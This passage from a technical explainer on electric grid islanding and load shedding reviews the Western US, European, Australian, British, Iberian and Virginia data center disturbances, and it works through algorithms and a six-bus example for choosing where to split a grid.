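To replace such an accidental split with a controlled one, engineers can choose the boundary years ahead and install equipment that opens the lines along it when a specified event occurs. Alternatively, a computer can calculate the boundary during the disturbance from the latest measurements. A planned boundary can be applied almost instantly but may not suit the power flows that day. Calculating the boundary allows it to follow the flows, but this depends on measurements and communication that may be failing by then. Utilities use planned schemes,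 while calculated islands still exist mainly in simulations.

### What an island needs to survive

An island's generation has to nearly match its load. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* describes the ideal as almost no imbalance, so that operators need only minor load shedding or generator adjustments. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021) also calls for enough line capacity within the island, because power that used to arrive over a severed line has to reach customers by another route.

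The generators in each island must also swing together. After a disturbance, some generators speed up while others slow down, and engineers call a group that swings together coherent. An island that contains parts of two groups moving apart will probably split again.

Each island also needs to control its own voltage, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. It needs its own generators or capacitors to keep voltage up, and a way to lower it after load shedding.

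An island has to match its neighbors' voltage, frequency and phase before it rejoins them, so a good boundary runs through substations with instruments to compare these on both sides. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) also requires every island to have a black-start generator, which can start without outside power.

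### Planned separation in the western United States

The western grid has obvious places to split because a few long lines connect remote power plants to cities. Controls called remedial action schemes carry out its planned separations. They detect a specified event and respond with preset switching.

On December 22, 1982, high winds toppled a tower on a 500-kV line into a tower on the parallel line, and the falling wires hit two 230-kV lines below. A remedial action scheme should have split the grid into two islands and disconnected some generators in the Pacific Northwest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reports that a faulty communication channel delayed the control signal. A backup scheme also failed, because its relay settings did not allow for the flows of such a severe disturbance. The grid broke into four islands, and more than 5 million people lost power.

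A larger set of schemes operated on July 2, 1996, with mixed results. A 345-kV line from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming arced to a tree, a faulty relay tripped the parallel line, and a remedial action scheme correctly shut down two of the plant's four generators. The grid held for more than 20 seconds. Then a zone 3 relay tripped a heavily loaded line between Montana and Idaho, and voltage collapsed around Boise. Relays soon opened the three 500-kV lines between Oregon and California, which had been carrying more than 4,000 MW south, and about four seconds later the grid had split into five islands.

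The Western Systems Coordinating Council, WECC's predecessor, described each island in a report. The Bonneville Power Administration (2023), a federal power agency, later released the report.

| Island | Frequency | Load lost | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Arizona, New Mexico and nearby areas | Fell to 59.1 Hz | 4,484 MW | Over 90% of the load back within 30 minutes |
| Pacific Northwest, Montana, western Canada | Rose | 100 MW | About 3,900 MW of generation tripped |
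| Utah, Colorado, Wyoming and nearby areas | Fell to 59.2 Hz, rose to 61.1 Hz, fell to 59.3 Hz | 3,348 MW | About 2,000 MW of generation tripped |
| Southern Idaho and part of eastern Oregon | Voltage collapsed | 3,368 MW | Last customers back after more than six hours |
| Northern Nevada | Rose to 60.75 Hz once separate | 550 MW | Last customers back after about three hours |

The council's event log shows that ordinary distance relays opened some of the boundaries between islands, including part of the one between California and Oregon, although the Task Force calls all five islands "pre-engineered". Out-of-step relays, which detect that two groups of generators have lost synchronism, separated Wyoming from Montana. The scheme that should have opened one line between Idaho and Utah operated 70 milliseconds after the line had tripped on its own zone 1 relay.

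Another scheme, designed to separate the northeastern part of the grid from the southeastern part, received its signal but was out of service. Utah and Colorado therefore stayed connected to California and Arizona, in an area about 5,000 MW short. Relays in Utah and Colorado shed about 3,000 MW of load. The freed power surged toward the southwest and helped push the two regions out of step, and the lines between them tripped. Utah and Colorado now had a surplus, which drove their frequency up to 61.1 Hz and caused generators to trip. As those generators were lost and customers were reconnected, frequency fell again, and relays and operators had to shed more load. The council concluded that load shedding had been disproportionate across the region.

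The next day, the same tree and faulty relay caused the same first trips. This time operators had reduced some power transfers, and they manually disconnected customers around Boise as voltage there fell. The grid did not split into islands. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* puts the load they cut at 600 MW, about a twentieth of the previous day's loss.

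The separation scheme was still out of service on August 10, 1996. Contact with trees tripped several 500-kV lines near Portland, faulty relays disconnected all 13 running generators at McNary Dam, and growing oscillations tripped the lines between Oregon and California. PNNL concludes that without the scheme, the split into four islands was delayed, unplanned and probably more violent. Frequency in the southwestern island fell to 58.5 Hz, and relays disconnected about 40 percent of its customers, according to an account published by the House Natural Resources Committee. The frequency took about 70 minutes to return to near normal.

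The whole grid lost more than 28,000 MW of load that day. The Task Force estimates that a working separation scheme would have kept the loss below 7,200 MW. Nobody can test that estimate, but even if the true figure were double, the scheme would have saved about half the lost load.

The western utilities later restored the scheme to service, and in 1997 they agreed on when a single utility may disconnect itself from the others. Under WECC's requirements, a utility may intentionally trip its tie lines, the lines that connect it to other utilities, only at 57.9 Hz or below and after a one-second delay, and preferably not at all. The last regular stage of load shedding is at 58.3 Hz, so a utility has to shed load with the others before it can disconnect. A utility that disconnected earlier could deprive its neighbors of generation they were relying on.

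A planned separation can also create an island that cannot sustain itself. In September 2011, heavy flows near the San Onofre nuclear plant in California triggered a separation scheme. San Diego became part of an island and then blacked out. FERC and NERC (2012) found that just before the separation, the lines at that boundary were carrying all the power flowing into the San Diego area. The scheme responded to excessive flow on those lines and did not assess whether the area could operate without them.

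### Accidental splits in Europe

On November 4, 2006, a German transmission operator switched off a double 380-kV line so a ship could pass beneath it. Other lines in northern Germany tripped, and the continental grid split into western, northeastern and southeastern islands. More than 15 million households lost power. In its *Interim Report* (2006), UCTE, the operators' association that preceded ENTSO-E, called this the most severe disturbance in its history. Modern Power Systems reports that the investigators concluded nobody could have stopped the split once the lines began to trip in sequence.

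The grid split again on January 8, 2021, at 14:05, this time into two islands, which operators rejoined at 15:08. The imbalances and the 2006 frequencies in the table are approximate.

| Island | Imbalance | Frequency | Load disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, west | 9,000 MW short | Fell to 49.0 Hz | About 17,000 MW |
| 2006, northeast | 10,000 MW surplus | Rose to 51.4 Hz | Little or none |
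| 2006, southeast | 800 MW short | Fell to 49.7 Hz | Little or none |
| 2021, northwest | 6,000 MW short | Settled near 49.84 Hz | About 1,700 MW, under contract |
| 2021, southeast | 6,000 MW surplus | Peaked at 50.6 Hz, settled at 50.2–50.3 Hz | Little |

The western island of 2006 lost only about 5 percent of its supply at the split, but it shed nearly twice that much load because generators also tripped as frequency fell. Frequency in the two islands that were short of power returned to normal within about 20 minutes. The northeastern island, which had a surplus, had more trouble because operators could not control enough of its generators to reduce output. Automatic shedding corrects a shortage in seconds, but Europe had no equally dependable way to remove a surplus in 2006.

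In 2021 no large group of households lost power. PSE's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021*, from Poland's transmission operator, explains that the 1,700 MW came from large customers in France and Italy who had agreed to be disconnected at a set frequency. CEENERGYNEWS reports the official finding that operators handled this split better than the one in 2006, partly because of lessons learned then and the binding European rules that followed. The location of the split also helped, because the northwestern island's shortage was small relative to its size, so frequency stayed far above 49 Hz, where general load shedding begins. The same operators and rules might have done less well with an island that depended on imports for a fifth of its power.

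### How to calculate a cut

A computer can treat the grid as a graph. Its nodes are buses, the junctions in substations where lines, generators and customers connect, and its edges are transmission lines. Splitting the grid means choosing a set of lines to open. The most common goal is to interrupt as little power as possible:

broken flow = sum of |P_ij| over every line whose ends lie in different islands

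P_ij is the power flowing from bus i to bus j before the split. The vertical bars take its absolute value, because interrupting a large flow in either direction disturbs the system.

Minimizing this sum alone can give a useless answer, so the methods add constraints. *REGRID-QAOA* (2026), which adapts the problem to a combination of quantum and ordinary computing, requires each island to be connected and each coherent group of generators to stay in one island. *Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) sets out a typical procedure:

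1. Measure how similarly the generators are moving.
2. Choose the number of groups and assign each generator to one.
3. Build the graph, with the current power flows as weights on the lines.
4. Assign every remaining bus to one of the generator groups so that the broken flow is small.
5. Open the breakers on all lines whose ends are now in different groups.

With only two groups and no constraints on balance or line capacity, step 4 is a standard minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. Adding those constraints makes it much harder. Mixed-integer optimization, which treats each line as a yes-or-no choice, can include them all but may become too slow on a large grid.

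The grouping can also be wrong. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that methods based only on the graph may produce islands whose generators fall out of step. Some methods work out the groups beforehand from a detailed system model, while others identify them from measurements during the event. A grouping from a model is ready at once, but a disturbance that changes the network may also change which generators move together.

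### A six-bus example

Suppose a small grid has six buses. After a disturbance, generators 1 and 2 swing together, and so do generators 5 and 6, but the rotor angles of the two pairs are moving apart.

| Bus | Generation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| 3 | – | 300 MW |
| 4 | – | 160 MW |
| 5 | 140 MW | 200 MW |
| 6 | 250 MW | 180 MW |

Eight lines carry the following flows.

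| Line | Flow | Line | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50 MW | 3 to 4 | 50 MW |
| 1 to 3 | 200 MW | 5 to 4 | 60 MW |
| 2 to 3 | 150 MW | 6 to 4 | 50 MW |
| 2 to 5 | 100 MW | 6 to 5 | 20 MW |

Isolating bus 6 would disrupt the least power flow, only 70 MW, but the coherency constraint rules it out. That cut would leave generator 5 connected to generators 1 and 2, which it is moving away from, so the instability would continue inside the larger island.

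Two reasonable candidate cuts remain, and they differ only in where they put bus 4. Cut A groups it with buses 5 and 6, and cut B groups it with buses 1, 2 and 3.

| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines opened | 2–5, 3–4 | 2–5, 4–5, 4–6 |
| Broken flow | 150 MW | 210 MW |
| Island with buses 1, 2 and 3 | 150 MW surplus | 10 MW short |
| Island with buses 5 and 6 | 150 MW short | 10 MW surplus |

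A method that minimizes interrupted power flow selects cut A. The island with buses 4, 5 and 6 then lacks generation for 150 MW of its 540 MW load, or 28 percent. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, its frequency falls at about 2.1 Hz per second, and the load-shedding program from the earlier example would need all four stages. Cut B interrupts more power, but 100 MW of it flows one way and 110 MW the other, so the two nearly cancel. The island with the shortage lacks generation for only 1.5 percent of its load. Its frequency falls at about 0.11 Hz per second, which gives governors time to respond if the generators have spare capacity.

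One remedy is to minimize broken flow plus w times the imbalance, where w is a weight the engineers choose. The total is then 150 + 150w for cut A and 210 + 10w for cut B, so cut B has the lower total when w is above about 0.43.

Cut B also has to be checked against line capacity. Bus 4 used to receive power over three lines and would now receive it only over the line from bus 3, where the flow would rise from 50 to 160 MW. If that line can carry only 120 MW, operators have to shed 40 MW at bus 4. This is much less than the 150 MW under cut A, but a program that checked only the island's total balance would have missed the overload, and the line might have tripped.

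### Tests of the algorithms

Researchers often test these methods on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard ten-generator model loosely based on the New England grid. In *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems*, Znidi, Davarikia and colleagues (2019) grouped buses by how closely their frequencies moved together, then looked for the cut that interrupted the least active and reactive power flow. In simulations, their method found a suitable split fast enough for real-time use. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020) also counts both kinds of power and reports that this made the islands more stable.

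Rashidi and Farjah's method determines both whether to split the grid and where. It uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when small differences between two motions grow and negative when they shrink. A trained classifier uses exponents from voltage measurements to predict whether the grid will lose stability, and exponents for pairs of generators determine which generators to group together. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that on the 39-bus system the method found correct islanding plans within the observation period after a fault.

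Reconnection has received less attention. *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (Cheng and Clark, 2026) treats choosing which lines to open and which to close again as one problem. The method first isolates the unstable part of the network. Once the stable islands have settled, it reconnects them only where a mathematical condition guarantees that the combined island will stay stable. Cheng and Clark tested the method on simplified linear networks and compared its speed and quality with those of mixed-integer optimization. Linear models leave out much of what happens in a real collapse, such as relays that trip when voltage sags.

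These results support the claim that a computer can quickly find a good cut if it has accurate data. None of them tests the whole process on a real grid, where sensors may drop out, breakers may stick and other relays may keep opening lines during the calculation. On July 2, 1996, the flows an algorithm would have used as input changed completely within the last four seconds.

### The case against deliberate separation

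The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the 2003 blackout, considered whether a region could have separated from the rest of the grid before the power surge reached it. The task force advised against such schemes because opening the lines could itself have caused oscillations and instability as damaging as the surge, and because no event that day could have triggered the separation in time.

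The objection about triggers is harder to answer. Until the last few minutes, the events in Ohio looked like a local problem, and a scheme sensitive enough to react to them would also have split the grid on many days when nothing worse followed. Once the surge was unmistakable, it crossed New York within seconds.

Both objections are weaker in the West. Engineers there know which long lines are likely to fail under stress, and they can study the effects of opening them. A western scheme can also trigger on the loss of specific lines, which avoids the need to interpret a surge in progress. In the denser eastern grid, the weak points move as utilities build. After 1965, utilities strengthened the links between New York City, northern New Jersey and southwestern Connecticut. By 2003 the weak points lay outside that whole area, so a boundary chosen in the 1960s would have been in the wrong place.

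The western failures show that planned schemes also have weaknesses. Periodic tests can catch a faulty channel or a disabled scheme. Finding an island that cannot balance generation and load requires studying power flows at different seasons and hours, which is one reason PRC-006 requires identifying and simulating islands.

*A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* presents a less drastic alternative to islanding, in which operators open a few lines so that regions remain joined by only one line each, called a bridge. Because power then has only one path between regions, a line failure inside one region hardly changes the flows in the others, as long as it doesn't cut anyone off. The regions still share frequency and reserves, but losing a bridge splits the grid.

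### Direct-current links

Direct-current links limit the spread of disturbances without any decision to separate the grids. A converter at one end turns alternating current into direct current, and another at the other end turns it back. Electronic controls set the flow, so the two grids do not have to run in step, and a fall in frequency on one side does not automatically draw power from the other. Quebec connects to its neighbors mainly in this way, and the surges of August 2003 had little effect on it, except for a small part of its load that alternating-current lines tied directly to Ontario.

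The drawback of the links, according to the Task Force, is that they do not provide instant help when a generator fails. Controls can partly make up for this. During the 2021 split, the Nordic grid automatically sent an extra 420 MW and the British grid an extra 60 MW over their direct-current links to the continent.

Those controls can also worsen a disturbance. As voltage fell in the Northwest on July 2, 1996, the direct-current line to southern California raised its current to keep its power constant, which put more strain on the surrounding grid. Later that afternoon, operators adjusted two links in Nebraska in the wrong direction, and for one to three minutes the links sent about 100 MW out of an island that was short of power. The converters block a frequency swing, but the people and software that control the flow can still pass a shortage from one side to the other.

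### Small generators and microgrids

A neighborhood with rooftop solar panels could become an island too, but small generators usually have to shut down when they lose the main grid. IEEE 1547, the main American standard for connecting them, gives them two seconds to do so. One reason is safety, since utility workers may assume that a disconnected line is dead. Another is that many breakers close again automatically a moment after a fault. If the local generators have drifted out of phase with the grid by then, the reconnection can damage equipment. Most small generators also can't control voltage or frequency for their neighbors.

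When a small island forms unplanned, frequency or voltage quickly leaves its normal range if local generation is well above or below local load, and the generator disconnects. If the two happen to match, almost nothing changes. The balance that planners want in a large island therefore makes a small, unplanned one hard to detect. To get around this, many inverters constantly nudge the frequency slightly. The main grid is too large for this to have any effect, but in a small island the nudges add up until the inverter trips.

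These rules can conflict with ride-through, because a rapid change in frequency may mean either that the generator is in an island and should shut down, or that the whole grid is in trouble and losing the generator would make things worse. On July 24, 2021, the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid for about an hour, and some customers lost power. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the European Union's agency for energy regulators, calls it essential to keep generators on local networks from tripping. Detection settings sensitive enough to catch every small island make that harder.

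A microgrid is a local network, such as a campus or a military base, that has permission and equipment to run alone. A switch at its connection to the utility opens before the microgrid starts to supply itself, so that the microgrid cannot energize the utility's lines. At least one of its generators or batteries sets the voltage and frequency for the others, and a controller sheds less important load if supply runs short. Its relays need separate settings for running connected and running alone, because a short circuit draws much less current without the main grid feeding it. Before the switch closes again, instruments check that both sides match, as they do between two large islands.

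## Where load shedding and protection fell short, 2016 to 2026

Every load-shedding program depends on assumptions about the grid, for example that frequency will fall slowly enough for relays to act, and that the feeders those relays disconnect only consume power. These assumptions failed in several disturbances between 2016 and 2026, although the relays mostly operated as engineers had set them.

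### South Australia, 2016

On September 28, 2016, two tornadoes damaged three 275-kV lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. According to *Power system stability in the age of renewable energy* (2025), by the German think tank Agora Energiewende, the dips triggered protection at nine wind farms, which cut their output. Imports from neighboring Victoria rose to fill the gap until the link between the two states overloaded and tripped. South Australia became an island and blacked out, and 850,000 customers lost power.

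The wind farms had ridden through the first dips, but their controls cut output once the number of dips within a short period passed a preset limit. The grid operator didn't know about this limit, so its models did not predict the drop in output.

The state lost about 900 MW of imports, roughly half of its demand, while few conventional generators were running. With a 50 percent imbalance and an H of 2 seconds, the equation for the initial fall in frequency gives 6.25 Hz per second, close to the actual rate. Australian load shedding started at 49 Hz. At 6 Hz per second, frequency takes 0.17 seconds to fall from 50 to 49 Hz and another 0.33 seconds to reach 47 Hz, where generators disconnect. If relays and breakers together need 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier worked example, the first customers lose power at 47.8 Hz, which leaves about a tenth of a second for all the later stages.

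A small part of the Czech grid failed in a similar way on July 4, 2025. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that an overloaded 220-kV line disconnected and the area's two remaining connections then tripped. Load and generation in the resulting island were so far apart that load shedding could not prevent its immediate collapse.

Finer thresholds would have made little difference in either place. When an island would start with half its supply missing, action is needed before it forms. For example, relays can shed load when the link overloads, a method Con Edison adopted after 1977. Slowing the fall in frequency also helps, and South Australia has since added several batteries of more than 100 MW that can raise their output in a fraction of a second. Its operator also reviewed the wind farms' protection settings.

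### Great Britain, 2019

On August 9, 2019, load shedding in Great Britain stopped the fall in frequency but relieved the grid much less than planned. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and an offshore wind farm and a gas plant lost output, although both should have ridden through the disturbance. Many small generators also disconnected because their protection wrongly detected a loss of the main grid. The grid lost almost 1,900 MW in about a minute and a half, and its operator had reserves for only about 1,000 MW. The small generators' disconnection reflects the conflict between island detection and ride-through that ACER raised after the Iberian split of 2021.

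Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the first British threshold for load shedding, and relays began to open feeders. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that over 1 million customers lost power for nearly an hour. The local network companies disconnected roughly 900 MW, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW. Small generators probably account for most of the difference. Some were on the feeders that the relays opened, and others may have tripped on their own at about the same time.

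Solar panels on a feeder reduce the relief the grid gets from disconnecting it. If the feeder's customers use 10 MW and the panels produce 7 MW, the feeder draws only 3 MW from the grid, so disconnecting it cuts off 10 MW of demand but relieves the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder is supplying 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. Planners had chosen which feeders to disconnect on the assumption that they carried only load.

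This did not cause a collapse in 2019 because the shortage was small and Britain had eight more stages. In a larger shortage, the same shortfall at every stage could use up the whole program.

Relays also cut off some essential users, including Newcastle Airport, which was not on the list of protected sites. The longest delays were on the railways, where one type of commuter train shut itself down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and some trains could not restart until a technician arrived. The trains' own protection, not a load-shedding relay, stopped them at a frequency that the national plan expected equipment to tolerate.

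### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), 55 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on March 20, 2026. Its chairs came from two unaffected grid operators, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel found that excessive voltage had driven the collapse, a first for a major European blackout.

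The grid had oscillated twice in the previous half hour. The first oscillation, at 0.63 Hz, came from the controls of a power plant connected through inverters. In the second, at about 0.2 Hz, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, both of which raise voltage. Because the oscillations had temporarily pulled voltage down, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power.

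Voltage was still within its limits at 12:32 but then began to rise quickly. The table combines times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and the panel's media briefing with Bialek's more detailed timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar trips near Granada |
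| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |

Plants first lowered their output to follow their schedules, not because of a fault. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the real power they produced, so they also absorbed less. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that if these plants ran at a typical ratio, the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. Each later disconnection removed more, including 165 MVAr when the plants near Granada disconnected. Voltage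 rose further, and other plants reached their own limits.

Some rooftop solar systems also disconnected because of high voltage. Their owners then drew the lost power from the grid, so demand appeared to rise. Net load on local networks increased by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada trip.

Operators had few ways to stop the voltage rise. Only ten conventional plants were providing voltage control, and several of them absorbed less reactive power than required. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, but operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time. Portugal required renewable plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and none of its generators tripped until the Spanish cascade was well under way.

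### How shedding load can raise voltage

The Iberian load-shedding relays operated between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, when falling frequency reached their thresholds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found they had performed as required. The relays were responding to a real shortage of generation, but high voltage was causing it, and disconnecting load raises voltage.

This happens partly because a transmission line both absorbs and produces reactive power. Its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, while the capacitance between its wires and the ground produces an amount that depends only on voltage. For a line that carries real power P at voltage V, the balance is approximately:

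net absorption = X × (P/V)² − B × V²

X is the line's series reactance and B its capacitive susceptance. A typical 400-kV line 200 kilometers long might have an X of 60 ohms and a B of 0.0008 siemens. With P in megawatts and V in kilovolts, the results are in MVAr.

| Power on the line | Absorbed | Produced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 375 | 128 | Absorbs 247 |
| 750 MW | 211 | 128 | Absorbs 83 |
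| 500 MW | 94 | 128 | Produces 34 |
| 250 MW | 23 | 128 | Produces 105 |

If relays disconnect 250 MW of customers at the far end and the flow drops from 750 to 500 MW, the line goes from absorbing 83 MVAr to producing 34 MVAr. This change of 117 MVAr on a single line is about 70 percent of the reactive power absorption the grid lost in the Granada trip. The disconnected customers' motors and transformers also stop absorbing reactive power.

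A feedback loop can then form in which high voltage trips generators, frequency falls, relays shed load, and voltage rises enough to trip more generators. Modern Power Systems says the Spanish government's investigators also thought load shedding might have added to the overvoltage.

However, load shedding probably did not change the outcome. Bialek reports that, according to the investigation, blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. Load shedding started two seconds after the third group of trips, when the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. The panel also simulated a grid with much more inertia, and it still lost synchronism.

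What happened on local networks is less certain. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, says in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that load shedding on the transmission grid worked correctly, but that it lacked the information to assess shedding on distribution networks. Albustami and Taha note that the panel also had few detailed recordings from those networks. The finding that the relays met their requirements is therefore much more certain than any estimate of how much each feeder helped or hurt.

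Three weeks later, on May 18, 2025, a smaller blackout in North Macedonia also began with high voltage. The grid was running above its 420-kV limit when all the transformers between its 400-kV and 110-kV networks tripped, according to ENTSO-E (2026). The lower-voltage network lost its supply and the country blacked out.

### Protection settings in Spain

Spanish rules left very little room between normal operating voltage and the voltage at which generators may disconnect, so the grid could be within its operating limit while some generators were about to trip. Most of the European Union keeps 400-kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service.

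Some plants tripped even earlier. The 400-kV grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kV when the first large trip occurred, triggered by a relay protecting a transformer that connected the grid to a 220-kV network of wind and solar plants. Transformers can adjust the ratio between the voltages on their two sides, but only slowly, so a rapid rise on one side can leave the other too high. Grid operators mainly monitored voltage at the transmission connection, while some relays measured it inside the plants' own networks.

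Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Some relays had thresholds set too low, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The panel could not explain most of the trips in the 928 MW group. pv magazine reports that several owners told investigators they had no fault records.

The spacing of the thresholds matters as much as any single setting. Suppose four plants trip at 422, 424, 426 and 428 kV, and each trip raises the voltage at the others by 3 kV. When the voltage reaches 422 kV, the first plant trips and raises it to 425 kV, which trips the second. The voltage then reaches 428 kV, and the other two trip together. If each trip raised the voltage by only 1 kV, the first would take it to 423 kV and the cascade would end there. Wider gaps between thresholds could also stop the cascade, as could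 a device that absorbed reactive power before the relays' delay ran out.

Companies on both sides had a stake in the explanation. Red Eléctrica said that improper generation trips set off the blackout and that conventional plants had failed to control voltage as the rules required. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, put more weight on Spain's voltage control system. It counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and noted that overvoltage had caused disconnections before. The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of the plants, paid for that study. The panel found fault with both the plants and the control system but did not assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. In August, Bialek reported no results yet.

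Two of the rules were also poor measures of performance. Conventional plants had to match their reactive power target at least 75 percent of the time, with no requirement on how quickly they responded and no financial penalty for missing it. A plant could meet that rule and still fail to respond when it mattered. Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a part of the panel's report reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026), so the overvoltage that caused the collapse of the Spanish grid did not qualify.

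### A defense plan for voltage

The panel called for defense plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to low frequency. This is hard because the two most common emergency actions, tripping load and tripping generators, both tend to make an overvoltage worse, according to EPRI.

The remaining options absorb reactive power or increase the flow on lines. Reactors can switch in automatically, and inverters and conventional generators can absorb more reactive power on command. A large battery in the right place can start charging, which adds load. EPRI also mentions an extreme measure, deliberately blacking out the area with the high voltage to save the rest of the grid, but calls it very risky and difficult to design.

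Automatic switching has the best operating record of these. France uses it for about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a fault on a large transformer lasted seven seconds, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went both too low and too high, but EPRI credits the scheme with helping to prevent a collapse. The event shows that automatic switching can keep up with a disturbance lasting only seconds. Because it began with a fault rather than a slow loss of absorption, it doesn't show that the same scheme would have prevented the blackout in Spain.

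Albustami and Taha tested a program that predicts overvoltage trips before they happen. For each possible next event, such as a plant trip or a line switching, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time the relay takes to act. It then predicts which relays would trip and searches for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would prevent this. In simulations of four standard test grids and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time a relay takes to act. On the four standard grids, its corrective actions prevented the trips whenever it calculated that prevention was possible.

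The program requires each relay's settings and the point where it measures voltage. Spanish investigators had trouble obtaining these data even after a national blackout. When the data are missing, the program uses upper and lower bounds and marks the plants for which these bounds don't support a safe conclusion. This would at least give operators a list of owners to ask.

The panel also recommended using automatic reactors, adopting the normal European voltage range in Spain, and checking protection settings after every unexpected trip. Its recommendations are voluntary. Spain had already started to address one of the main causes in October 2025, when Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage. The plants already had the technical ability to do this.

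### Data centers that disconnect together

Large customers can cause a similar chain reaction by disconnecting from the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230-kV line in Northern Virginia, and protection correctly removed the line from service. Nearby data centers switched to backup power, which took 2,970 MW of load off the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that this raised voltage, and a second group of data centers with 1,099 MW of load then disconnected.

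PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of almost 3,800 MW and the largest such event in PJM's history. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. Nobody else lost power. But the surplus was about as large as the one the 2003 blackout left in the rest of the eastern grid, and this time a single line had started it.

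The eastern grid is large enough to absorb such a loss. On an isolated grid with 50,000 MW of load and an H of 4 seconds, the same loss would leave a 7.6 percent surplus of generation, and frequency would initially rise by 0.57 Hz per second. If governors did not respond, frequency would reach 61.8 Hz in about three seconds, the level at which generators on the eastern grid could trip immediately under the older version of PRC-024.

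Virginia had already lost large amounts of data center load twice. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* describes how a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kV line caused a series of voltage dips on July 10, 2024, each lasting only milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected at 60 points served by 25 substations, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). A loss of similar size followed on February 17, 2025.

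Data centers have good reason to switch to batteries during a voltage dip. Computer power supplies can typically tolerate a complete loss of voltage for about 20 milliseconds, and even a fast breaker takes longer than that to clear a fault. The switch is harmless to the grid if the site returns to normal supply within a second or so. It becomes a problem when the controls respond to the dip, or to several in a row, as they would to a longer outage and move the site to diesel generators. Some sites then need staff to switch them back to the grid. The wind farms in South Australia had a similar limit on repeated dips.

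When one site disconnects unnecessarily, its owner loses little more than some diesel fuel. The risk comes from many sites making the same choice. The 60 connection points in 2024 averaged 25 MW each. Suppose each disconnects unnecessarily in one fault out of ten. If the sites behaved independently, a typical fault would remove about six of them, or 150 MW, and losing all 60 at once would be practically impossible. If they all have the same threshold and experience the same dip, the average loss is still 150 MW, but nine faults out of ten remove nothing and the tenth removes 1,500 MW, which the grid has to be able to survive.

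Zone 3 relays had created this kind of hidden common weakness in 2003, but utilities owned those relays, and NERC's standards could apply to them. In this case, the settings belong to customers. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an engineer who designs data center power systems, notes that NERC traced all of the 2024 loss to protection on the customers' side. The engineer argues that the industry should support better settings in its own interest.

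Large customers other than data centers also have sensitive equipment. In slides from a February 2026 NERC conference (NERC, 2026), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, listed three events since 2023 in which a single industrial site with electronic motor drives disconnected after a fault. ERCOT had 5,728 MW of large loads in operation that had gone through its connection process, and another 17,181 MW with approved plans or permission to connect.

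### New duties for large loads

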